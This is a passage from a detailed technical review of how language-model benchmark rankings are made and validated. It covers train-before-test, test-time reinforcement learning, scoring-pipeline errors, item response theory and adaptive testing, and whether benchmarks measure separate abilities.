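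For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning predicted benchmark rankings after it, with a τ of 0.78. This is good evidence that the final order was already present in the models rather than created by fine-tuning. It doesn't show what that order reflects, since larger models also have better perplexity. For models already trained to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction training, which tends to raise benchmark scores while making models worse at predicting ordinary text.

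They also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This combination, called the first component, accounted for 70% of the variance under direct evaluation and 86% after training. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. A model's score on this component rises with its training computation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components in direct evaluation may reflect uneven practice rather than distinct abilities.

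### Is this the ranking people want?

Most people use a model as its developer released it, so a ranking of what models could do after more training doesn't tell them which one to use today. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend their measure of "model potential" alongside direct evaluation, for people choosing a model to adapt. Zhang's plainer account of the method, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026), compares direct evaluation to an exam for which some students happen to have taken the right course. That preparation is a real advantage, though, when a model will be used without further training.

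Zhang and colleagues give three reasons against ignoring the disagreement and picking the benchmark closest to the intended use. They argue that benchmarks of the same skill conflict, so choosing one is a gamble, that no benchmark exactly matches an application, and that companies often adapt models before using them. The strength of the third reason depends on what share of users adapt their models.

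The practical objections are harder to answer. Some commercial providers don't make it easy to fine-tune their models, so for now the method leaves out many of the models that people most want to compare. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers and say that a leaderboard based on their method would give them a reason to change. Many benchmarks also lack training data (AIME has no official training set), and Zhang and colleagues ask designers to supply it in future. The fine-tuning is also expensive, but they argue that fewer benchmarks would be enough if rankings carry over from one to another. That works for models of very different sizes, but among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ is 0.28, which is too low to make a second benchmark redundant.

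*Leaderboard Incentives* models developers as players in a game and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever the developers choose, at least one could gain by changing only its own choice. Under mild conditions, giving all models the same tuning before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, in which models rank by their underlying quality. If this holds for real developers, equal tuning would reduce the incentive for extra practice as well as correct for it afterwards.

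### Practice without a training set

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, deal with the missing training data by using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely. The model first trains on a single problem with a known answer to learn the form of the task. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions, without the answer key. It generates 32 answers to each question, and those that match the most common answer are rewarded.

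Across a set of open models, this raised Spearman's ρ between GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. That corresponds to τ rising from roughly 0.41 to 0.74, similar to the improvement Zhang and colleagues found for the same benchmarks with different models.

To check whether practising on the test questions inflates scores, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. Accuracy on the unseen half was almost as high. They also report that the new method is more stable than ordinary fine-tuning. One small model's MATH-500 score varied by over 16 points depending on which of four datasets they fine-tuned it on, but by less than 1 point when they changed the single starting problem for the new method. The two figures aren't comparable, because swapping a whole dataset is a much bigger change than swapping one problem. But the 16-point variation is a serious problem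 for train-before-test in mathematics, because a ranking could depend on who chose the training data.

The method is also faster than fine-tuning. For a model with 600 million parameters on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while fine-tuning took 32 times as long. It needs a task where agreement between answers is a sign of correctness, which rules out writing code. The first stage can be essential. Without it, one model on a medical benchmark learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because unanimous answers always earn the reward.

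Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that developers had fine-tuned for mathematics. In the scores published with those versions, they led the base model by 27 points on average. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity. But many of the fine-tuned versions had been trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so giving the base model similar training could close the gap whether the original gain was in familiarity or in skill. The 3,072-token limit on answers may also have held back models that reason at length.

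### From answers to scores

One of their results points to the second cause of disagreement. A Llama base model and its fine-tuned version had published scores of 0.6% and 50.0% on MATH-500. After both were given the same practice, one solved problem and some unmarked ones, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. Since the base model improved so much with so little practice, it could probably already do much of the mathematics, and may have been giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

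Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, looked for problems of this kind in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which contain 23 tasks, using ten models. They divide the route to a score into five stages: assembling the questions, writing the prompt, running the model, extracting and marking the answer, and combining the marks. Mistakes at any stage can be enormous:

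- RedSage-Bench stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the program cut it off before it had answered. Fixing this added 85.9 points.
- SecEval allowed answers of five tokens, but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The model's 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the key. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%.
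- On one CTI-Bench task, the program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and because unreadable answers didn't count, the score was 100%.

Such mistakes affect some models and not others, so they change rankings. Berriche and colleagues wrote a common testing program that keeps the questions and answer keys but standardises the rest, and uses another language model to mark the answers. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the computer security part of MMLU, models specialised for cybersecurity had originally taken the first three places. Under the common program, no specialised model made the top five, and the original winner, Primus-Nemotron, came eighth. Spearman's ρ between the old and new rankings was −0.47 on this test and at most 0.73 on the others. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that some choices are debatable,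 such as whether to give partial credit, so the new rankings aren't simply the correct ones.

CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both have models rate the severity of software flaws and name the group behind an attack. Their rankings of ten models had a τ-b of 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for naming the attacker, which means about 65% and 62% of model pairs were in the same order. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to incompatible scoring rules.

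For severity, CTI-Bench reports the average error, where lower is better, while AthenaBench converts that error to a score where higher is better, 100 × (1 − error / 7.7), with a minimum of zero. The conversion alone can't reorder models if the reader knows which direction is better, but the handling of unreadable answers can. AthenaBench's program leaves these answers out, and counting them as the worst possible error lowers the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 56 points.

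CTI-Bench and AthenaBench rank models differently at identifying attackers. Chance probably accounts for a good part of the disagreement, because the tests have just 50 and 100 questions. CTI-Bench also has a lenient rule that gives credit for naming a related group, while AthenaBench marks answers simply right or wrong. Llama-3.3 scored 70% on CTI-Bench and 0% on AthenaBench. But the published scores suggest that leniency isn't the main problem, because the rankings agree less under CTI-Bench's strict rule (τ-b = 0.13) than under its lenient one (τ-b = 0.20).

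### One component, two rankings

Berriche and colleagues also found that the first principal component explained 95% of the variation in scores across all 23 tasks. They take this to mean that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single dimension. This seems hard to reconcile with a τ-b of 0.24 between two tests of the same task.

One reason is that τ ignores the gaps between scores, while a few large gaps can dominate the variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came first and second at naming attackers on both benchmarks, far ahead of most of the others. Among the other eight models, the two benchmarks put 18 of the 28 pairs in opposite orders (using the lenient rule). A component that mainly separates two leaders from the rest reveals little about how the rest are ordered. The component also summarises all 23 tasks, so particular pairs can agree much less than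 the average pair.

The 95% may also have little to do with differences between models. Berriche and colleagues describe a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, and they standardised the columns. An analysis set up that way mostly picks up which tasks are hard for every model. Under the common testing program, all ten models scored between 78% and 95% on one set of multiple-choice questions, and none scored above 9% at identifying attack techniques on CTI-Bench. Differences like that can swamp everything else, as in this invented case:

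| Task | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Hard | 6% | 8% | 10% |

More than 99% of the variance in these six scores is between the two tasks, yet the tasks rank the models in exactly opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues' 86% figure, by contrast, reflects differences between models, because their analysis gives each model a score on the component.

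## Does ranking by estimated ability work better than ranking by accuracy?

Accuracy counts every item equally. Psychologists often estimate how much each item reveals about ability and weight the answers accordingly. For language models, this weighting gives clearly better rankings when each model answers only a few dozen items. The gain is usually small when every model answers a full benchmark.

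### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory (IRT) describes the chance that a given model answers a given item correctly. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b:

p = logistic(θ − b).

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If x is a model's ability minus an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of getting an item right when the two are equal, 73% when the item is one unit easier, and 27% when it is one unit harder. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives this formula for language models that mark students' short answers, where each student answer is an item.

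Nobody can observe θ or b, so they are estimated by finding the values that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. If the difficulties are known, the best estimate of a model's ability is the one at which its expected number of right answers equals its actual number. Two models that took the same items and got the same number right therefore receive the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved. When all the language models take the same items, the Rasch model ranks them in the same order as accuracy does.

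The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

p = logistic(a(θ − b)).

Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Raising ability from one unit below an item's difficulty to one unit above raises the chance from 12% to 88% if a = 2, but only from 38% to 62% if a = 0.5. The best estimate of a model's ability, θ, is now the value at which its expected total equals its actual total, with each item weighted by its a. So models that take the same items rank by the sum of the discriminations of the items they solved.

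Take three items with difficulty 0 and two models that each solve two of them.

| Model | Item 1 (a = 0.5) | Item 2 (a = 1) | Item 3 (a = 2) | Accuracy | Weighted total | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% | 1.5 | −0.19 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 3 | 1.35 |

At an ability of 1.35, the three chances of success are 0.66, 0.79 and 0.94, and 0.5 × 0.66 + 1 × 0.79 + 2 × 0.94 comes to 3, which is Y's weighted total. If all three discriminations were 1, both models would get 0.69. (The gap of 1.54 has a standard error of about 1.7, so three items are far too few to show that Y is better.)

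When everyone takes the same test, the two-parameter model gives extra credit for hard items only if they also discriminate better. Changing the three difficulties would change both estimates but leave Y ahead, because difficulty doesn't appear in the weighted total. Writers on IRT often say that it gives more credit for hard items, which isn't true in this case.

Weighting items by discrimination can rank a model above another that has more right answers. In the six-item table at the start of this report, B solved items 3 and 4 but missed item 5, and C did the opposite. If items 3 and 4 had discriminations of 0.8 and item 5 had 2, C would rank above B despite having three right answers to B's four.

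Weighting is most obviously useful for faulty items. If the answer key is wrong, as in the GSM8K problem about Tina's soda, strong models lose the point and a weak model may gain it by giving the same wrong answer. Such an item has a discrimination near or below zero. Xu and colleagues found a small proportion of such items in MATH-500, AMC23 and two years of AIME.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that rankings by estimated ability and by accuracy differed more on benchmarks whose items varied more in discrimination. This follows almost directly from the formula, and it doesn't show which ranking is better.

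Letting discrimination vary between questions seems to describe models' answers better. On the English version of MGSM, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a misfit of 0.420 for the one-parameter model and 0.383 for the two-parameter model. Adding a third parameter, for guessing, lowered the misfit only to 0.381.

### Giving each model its own test

Item difficulty matters when models are tested on different items. A model that scores 80% on the easy half of a benchmark may be weaker than one that scores 60% on the hard half, but their average scores don't show this. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulated results with missing entries and found that ranking by average score became less accurate as more entries were missing, while item response theory (IRT) recovered the true order. The paper acknowledges that the simulated answers came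 from a two-parameter IRT model, which gave IRT an advantage it might not have on real data.

Because IRT can compare models that took different items, a tester can choose items to suit each model. The usual guide is Fisher information, which measures how much an answer narrows down the ability estimate. For the two-parameter model it is

I = a² × p × (1 − p).

An item gives the most information, a²/4, when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Thirty items with a = 1 and difficulty that matches the model's ability give a standard error of 0.37. If the items were all two units too easy, it would take about 71 of them to reach the same standard error.

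| Discrimination | Information at the right difficulty | Information when the item is 3 units too easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

When items match a model's ability in difficulty, one with discrimination a = 2 gives as much information about that ability as sixteen with a = 0.5. If the model is far too strong for the items, it will almost certainly answer the a = 2 item correctly, so that item gives less information than a single a = 0.5 item.

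Adaptive testing, which education researchers developed for human examinees, uses these quantities in a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the model's ability.
2. Give it the unused item with the most information at that ability.
3. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.
4. Repeat until the test reaches a set length or the standard error is small enough.

The first IRT methods for shortening language-model benchmarks gave every model the same short test, so some items were bound to be too easy or too hard for any particular model. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo et al.) grouped similar items and kept about 100 per benchmark. In 2025, metabench (Kipnis et al.) kept the most informative items.

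### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers test a model many times during this stage, as its output improves from near-random text to fairly competent answers, so no fixed set of items suits it throughout.

They used the results of 102 models on the public Open LLM Leaderboard to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of items in six benchmarks. They left out fine-tuned models, which form clusters of near-copies, and any relatives of the models they planned to test. Then they tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters.

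They measured validity by rank distance, which is the number of places between a checkpoint's rank by estimated ability on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same ability. They paired ARC Challenge with MMLU for knowledge and reasoning, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande for common sense. Using plain accuracy for the second ranking is a good choice because it prevents IRT from improving the agreement merely by changing both rankings in the same way.

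With ten items per benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking had an average rank distance of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for the baseline, Anchor Points, an earlier method that groups items by how models answer them. If these are places among the 102 fitted models, two unrelated rankings would differ by about 34 places on average.

Hofmann and colleagues also separated the effect of estimating ability from the effect of choosing items:

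| Average rank distance | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Ability from random items | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Ability from chosen items | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Scoring by ability instead of accuracy accounted for more of the improvement than choosing the items did. But at 500 items the whole difference is less than one place, and accuracy on the complete benchmarks also gave 9.1. The results are also somewhat noisy, since 100 random items did worse than 50 when scored by accuracy. With 100 items, the full method beat accuracy for all six models. That consistency is reassuring because hundreds of checkpoints from six training runs are much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate models.

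Metabench, a fixed test with about 143 items per benchmark, had a rank distance of 8.7, while Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive test, had 8.6 with the same number of items. For ranking a model once, a well-chosen fixed test did about as well as an adaptive one.

Choosing items adaptively made a larger difference to how smoothly scores rose during training. Hofmann and colleagues divided the sum of a score's upward and downward movements by its net change over the run, so a steady rise gives a value close to 1. With 100 items, the average was 19.8 for accuracy, 17.8 for ability estimated from random items and 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. TinyBenchmarks averaged 30.5, which is consistent with an earlier criticism by Madaan and colleagues that IRT methods make scores less stable.

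The rank distances don't cover mathematics, because GSM8K had no other mathematics benchmark to be compared with. Its training curves give a partial answer. On 100 random GSM8K items, the curves were less smooth with estimated ability than with accuracy (28.9 against 22.2). The figure fell only when the items were chosen rather than drawn at random, which brought it to 9.1.

The adaptive tests also contained fewer mislabelled questions. Hofmann and colleagues used an existing audit of MMLU to identify the mislabelled questions, and counted an average of 0.75 in a random set of 100 and 0.01 in an adaptive set.

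### Adding the length of the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu and colleagues' Latency-Response Theory model, or LaRT, uses the length of this text as a second source of evidence, much as psychologists use the time a student spends on a question. With some letters changed to avoid confusion with Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, its equations are:

- chance of a right answer = Φ(aθ + b)
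- log(length) = ω − φs + error, where the error has variance λ
- θ and s each have a standard normal distribution across models, with correlation r

The first line is a two-parameter IRT model that uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, with a higher b meaning an easier item. In the second line, s is the language model's "speed" (fast models write less), ω is the amount of reasoning an item usually needs, and φ is how strongly length on that item depends on speed. The third line connects the first two. If slower models tend to be more able, r is negative, and long answers raise a model's ability estimate.

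Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using two prompts for each. Removing entries with no right answers left 138. The correlation was strongly negative on all four benchmarks and strongest on the hardest ones.

Length can add only a limited amount of information about a model's ability. Once the model's speed is known precisely, the total information is 1 / (1 − r²) plus the usual information from the items. If r is −0.8, the value in Xu and colleagues' simulations, the first term is 2.8 instead of 1. The extra 1.8 is about as much information as three well-targeted items with a discrimination of 1 provide, which is useful on a 30-item AIME but hardly noticeable on 500 items.

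To test prediction, the study pooled AMC23 and two years of AIME into 100 items. It estimated the item parameters from 100 of 128 entries. For each of the other 28, it estimated ability from 80 items and predicted the answers to the remaining 20, repeating this until every item had been predicted. The average absolute error was 0.183 for LaRT and 0.269 for ordinary IRT, and LaRT did better in all five rounds.

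This is the best evidence for LaRT, because it comes from predicting right and wrong answers on items that weren't used to estimate ability. But absolute error is a poor measure here, because it can be lower for overconfident predictions than for accurate ones. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each item correctly, predicting 0.7 every time gives an average absolute error of 0.42, while predicting certain success gives 0.30. Part of LaRT's advantage could therefore come from more extreme predictions. Squared error would have avoided this problem, since on average it is lowest when the prediction equals the true chance.

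Xu and colleagues also say LaRT has better validity, by which they mean consistent rankings across datasets, but they tested this on only one dataset. They divided MATH-500 into five sets of 100 items, estimated every entry's ability on each set, and added up the variances of the five estimates for all 138 entries. The total was 2.01 for LaRT and 2.34 for IRT.

By this report's definitions, that is reliability, and the improvement is small. The totals correspond to a typical spread of 0.12 and 0.13 per entry, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.

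Lower variance doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate. Suppose a tester based 80% of each score on a model's answers and 20% on a fixed trait unrelated to ability, such as the number of letters in the model's name. The fixed part would be the same on all five sets, so the variance would fall by 36%.

LaRT has some protection against this, because a trait unrelated to correct answers would have an r near zero and get almost no weight. But length does correlate with ability across these models as a group, so it gets weight. Some models write more on all five sets than others of equal ability. LaRT would overrate those models each time, and the repeated error would count as consistency in the test.

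A fairer test would compare models' LaRT ranking on one benchmark, such as AMC23, with their accuracy ranking on another, such as AIME, as Hofmann and colleagues did with other pairs. Comparing LaRT rankings on both wouldn't be enough, since they could agree just because a wordy model is probably wordy on both. Xu and colleagues could have run this test because they had the same models' answers to all four benchmarks.

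The LaRT paper compared LaRT only with IRT, on the grounds that earlier work had already shown IRT to be more valid than other methods. That work, by Hofmann and colleagues, measured rank distance between different benchmarks, whereas LaRT's lower variance is within a single benchmark, MATH-500. Together, the two results don't show that LaRT is more valid than accuracy.

### When fewer right answers rank higher

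On AIME 2025, LaRT placed a model with 14 right answers above a model with 15:

| Model | Right answers, of 30 | Average length in tokens | Place of the three, IRT | Place of the three, LaRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 15 | 5,168 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 14 | 5,922 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

A difference of one problem out of 30 is well within chance, so it's statistically reasonable to let length decide a near-tie if longer reasoning usually goes with greater ability. LaRT also doesn't simply reward the wordiest model, since Qwen3-32B wrote the most and stayed third. Xu and colleagues take the example as a sign that the method balances length against difficulty and discrimination.

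A ranking that uses response length is harder to defend as a leaderboard. Someone who pays by the token would see a model move from second to first because it wrote about 15% more, even though it solved one problem fewer. Developers who cared about their rank could also raise it by training models to write more, and the correlation that justifies using length might then disappear.

Answer lengths are also hard to compare. One of the two prompts told models to "be clear and concise", so a model that followed instructions well may have lost credit for it. Xu and colleagues counted tokens with each model's own tokenizer, and tokenizers divide the same text differently. They also cut answers off at 10,240 tokens. Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens, so it probably reached that limit on some problems, which would have affected both its length and its number of right answers. They acknowledge that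 some models reason at length and still get hard items wrong, which would violate the assumption that the correlation is the same for all models.

### Rankings of thousands of models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, present a method called ATLAS for finished models. They fitted item parameters to between about 3,500 and 4,700 models per benchmark, also from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used a three-parameter model,

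p = c + (1 − c) × logistic(a(θ − b)),

where c is the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items at each step, so that models don't all get the same ones, and stops when the standard error is low enough, after at least 30 items and at most 500.

Estimated ability and accuracy ranked models very similarly, with correlations of 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues emphasise that 23% of models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag moved more than ten places, but that is a small move among more than 3,000 models.

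They also point out that ability estimates stay spread out near the top, where accuracies bunch together. But spreading out the estimates also increases their errors. On 1,300 equal items, the standard error of ability is about three and a half times as large for a model at 98% accuracy as for one at 50%. A wider gap in estimated ability is therefore not necessarily more certain.

Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande received ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. Li and colleagues explain that the first solved more of the hard items, which also discriminated better. Its higher estimate must come from the discrimination, because in a three-parameter model difficulty alone would favor the second model. A right answer to a very hard item counts for less because it may be a lucky guess, and missing an easy item counts heavily against a model.

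Rankings by ability were more stable than rankings by accuracy on all five benchmarks, as measured by split-half correlations averaged over ten random splits, though accuracy rankings were already very stable. Spearman's ρ rose from 0.943 to 0.981 on WinoGrande, from 0.985 to 0.993 on GSM8K and from 0.994 to 0.996 on HellaSwag. Some of the improvement likely resulted from the method itself, because the item parameters came from the full set of items. An item therefore got more weight if it agreed with others, including items in the opposite half.

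Agreement between separate benchmarks is stronger evidence. Between GSM8K and MMLU Elementary Mathematics, the rank correlation ρ was 0.504 when models were ranked by accuracy and 0.738 when they were ranked by estimated ability. This corresponds to the two benchmarks ordering roughly 67% and 77% of model pairs the same way. Between MMLU's college and high-school chemistry tests, ρ was 0.439 for accuracy and 0.904 for ability.

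These gains are surprisingly large. On GSM8K, ability and accuracy are almost interchangeable, which means much of the first gain must come from MMLU. It's also hard to see how reweighting the same chemistry answers could turn such weak agreement into nearly perfect agreement. Before estimating ability, Li and colleagues removed items that didn't separate strong models from weak ones. If they calculated accuracy on all the items, this filter may explain some of the gains. Both gains also concern only convergent validity. Testing discriminant validity would require comparing mathematics with chemistry.

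Estimating ability doesn't make all benchmarks agree. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that estimated abilities aligned closely across most of the benchmarks it used for pretraining, but less closely across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and a multilingual version of MMLU.

Li and colleagues then used ARC to test whether item parameters fitted to one group of models work for another. These are the results with the strictest stopping rule:

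| Models tested | Average error in ability | Average error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of all models | 0.084 | 3.2 points |
| 321 models of the Mixtral family, with none used for fitting | 0.091 | 4.4 points |
| 322 models released from May 2024, with only earlier ones used for fitting | 0.126 | 4.4 points |

The method worked well for an unfamiliar model family and somewhat less well for newer models. But the error in ability is the difference between the estimates from the short adaptive test and the full benchmark, and Li and colleagues calculated both with the same item parameters. If those parameters were wrong for Mixtral models, both estimates could be wrong in the same way. The last column is a more independent check because it compares the method's predicted accuracy on the whole benchmark with the models' actual accuracy. An average error of 4.4 points is too large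 to rank models that are close together.

In mathematics, choosing items adaptively helped less. On GSM8K, ATLAS with 70 items estimated ability with the same average error (0.150) as 100 random items. Its error in estimating accuracy was larger, at 3.9 points against 2.6 for the random items. Metabench's two fixed tests had smaller errors than ATLAS on both measures, but they used 237 and 249 items.

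Li and colleagues also compared how well the IRT models behind these methods fit the data, using an index on which values above 0.10 mean poor fit. ATLAS scored 0.04 to 0.07 and metabench 0.04 to 0.14. For tinyBenchmarks, which estimated up to 15 separate abilities from 395 models, they report values between 364 and 647. Values that large suggest that the calculation failed, so they are weak evidence of how good the tinyBenchmarks items are.

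### How many models does it take to weigh an item?

All these methods depend on item parameters, which in turn depend on the models tested on those items. A school test can draw on many thousands of students. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that a benchmark may have results from only tens or hundreds of distinct models. Running the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't increase the number of distinct models.

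Estimates can fail completely when there are few models. If every model above a certain ability solves an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Xu and colleagues compared parameters estimated from smaller groups with those from all 140 of their entries. Under ordinary IRT, the error in discrimination was 28.8 with 50 entries, 5.5 with 75 and 0.9 with 100. They call the 50-entry estimates unusable. LaRT's error was 3.9 with 50 entries, but the two methods were about equal with more entries.

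*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulty of questions in AMC23, three years of AIME and MATH-500 from only 12 models. The paper treats the estimates as stable because leaving out any one model changed them little. This is limited evidence, since each re-estimate still used 11 of the same 12 models. A different 12 models might give quite different difficulties.

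Related models make the shortage worse. Xu and colleagues' 138 entries include many models twice, once for each prompt, and a large share come from the Qwen family. Xu and colleagues suggest a version of LaRT that would account for model families. Takayama and Shimizu also assume that models are independent when they compute standard errors, and they warn that related models violate this assumption.

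Takayama and Shimizu address small samples by using more information from each model. For some models, the probability assigned to the correct option on multiple-choice items is published. A model that gave it 0.9 and one that gave it 0.4 might both be marked right, but the probabilities distinguish them. Takayama and Shimizu fit a single two-parameter statistical model to both the probabilities and the right-or-wrong scores, so that models without published probabilities can stay in the comparison. In simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the item parameter estimates more than adding the same number with only right-or-wrong scores.

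When Takayama and Shimizu applied IRT to MMLU results from two sources, the estimated abilities shifted systematically with the testing procedure. IRT therefore doesn't remove the scoring problems that Berriche and colleagues found. Takayama and Shimizu define ability as performance on a given benchmark under a given procedure, and they caution against reading it as general reasoning.

A similar caution applies to discrimination. An item gets a high weight when success on it correlates with success on the other items, whatever the reason. If the models differ mainly in their familiarity with multiple-choice questions, the items that depend most on that familiarity will get the highest weights.

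The strongest new models are particularly hard to measure because the item parameters come from older ones. Hofmann and colleagues explain that if none of the fitted models solved an item, the method can't estimate how hard it is, so all such items get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all the fitted ones will soon be given only those items. They recommend refitting regularly, but that won't help much on a saturated contest, because an item that a model has a 97% chance of solving gives about a ninth as much information as an equally discriminating item that it has a 50% chance of solving.

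## Do benchmarks measure separate abilities?

A model's score on a multiple-choice mathematics test might reflect mathematical ability, skill at multiple choice, or a general ability that would raise its score on almost any test. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix can help distinguish these explanations if it covers at least two abilities, each tested in at least two ways.

### Two abilities in two formats

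Suppose someone tests a group of models on reasoning and on knowledge, using a multiple-choice test and a free-response test for each. In the free-response tests, models write the answers themselves. Here are invented correlations between the four tests.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, free response | Knowledge, multiple choice | Knowledge, free response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
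| Reasoning, free response | 0.70 | 0.80 | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 | |
| Knowledge, free response | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The values in the 0.80s are reliabilities. The 0.70s are correlations between tests of the same ability in different formats, and they should be high (convergent validity). The 0.40s are correlations between tests of different abilities in the same format, and the 0.30s are correlations between tests that share neither ability nor format. Both sets should be well below 0.70 (discriminant validity). If the 0.40s were much higher than the 0.30s, the format would be affecting the rankings.

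These numbers assume that 30% of the variance in each test comes from general ability, 40% from the specific ability, 10% from the format and 20% from error. If these parts are independent, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the shares they have in common. Other mixtures give quite different matrices:

| Models differ mostly in | General, specific, format, error | Same ability, different format | Different ability, same format | Different ability and format |
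|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific abilities | 30, 40, 10, 20% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Skill with the format | 30, 10, 40, 20% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| General ability | 70, 5, 5, 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The bottom row has the highest correlation between two reasoning tests (0.75), but a reasoning test there predicts the knowledge ranking just as well. It therefore has no discriminant validity, which checking only whether the reasoning tests agree would not reveal.

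### Reasoning against knowledge

Desai and colleagues built an approximate grid of models and benchmarks because no complete one was available. They collected answers from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each benchmark, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Seventeen went into four capability groups (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and the other 39 went into seven safety groups, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

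Desai and colleagues then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM. That comparison covered 14 benchmarks, eight of which require free-text answers that match the key exactly. The models' answers showed real problems. On bAbI, for example, the prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

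The same rule didn't apply to the six multiple-choice benchmarks, though. The four remaining free-text benchmarks had matched HELM's order, so an average ρ of 0.74 over all ten remaining benchmarks means some of the multiple-choice ones must also have ranked the three models differently from HELM.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, two from the same capability group ranked models no more similarly than two from different groups. Summarisation was the exception, and without it the difference in average ρ rounds to zero.

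Desai and colleagues also tested this with individual answers, on the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong:

1. Take two benchmarks and cut the longer one to the length of the shorter.
2. Hide 20% of the models' results.
3. Fit the Rasch model to the rest twice, once with a single ability per language model across both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark.
4. Use both versions to predict the hidden results, and compare their AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

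Separate estimates raised AUC by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, by 0.011 for one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, the mixed pairs should gain most, but by this measure the reasoning benchmarks differ more from one another than from the knowledge benchmarks.

This result may reflect the choice of benchmarks in the group as much as the ability they are meant to measure. The group combines GSM8K and MATH with law-school logic puzzles, choosing the most likely end to an everyday scene, and filling gaps in tables of data. The set-up may also have blurred the distinction between reasoning and knowledge. Models had five tokens for a multiple-choice answer, and the MATH prompt asked for only the final answer, so models that don't reason privately before they reply had little chance to reason.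 The MATH sample also had only 30 problems, which makes its ranking about as noisy as AIME's. The result is good evidence that the usual labels don't separate these benchmarks, but weaker evidence about how reasoning and knowledge relate when models can work through a problem.

Mixing generations of models doesn't explain the result. Desai and colleagues analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 separately from the 26 later ones, and the difference within capability groups was still about zero in each half. But each half mixes very small models with very large ones, so differences in general ability could be obscuring finer distinctions.

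### Safety benchmarks that don't converge

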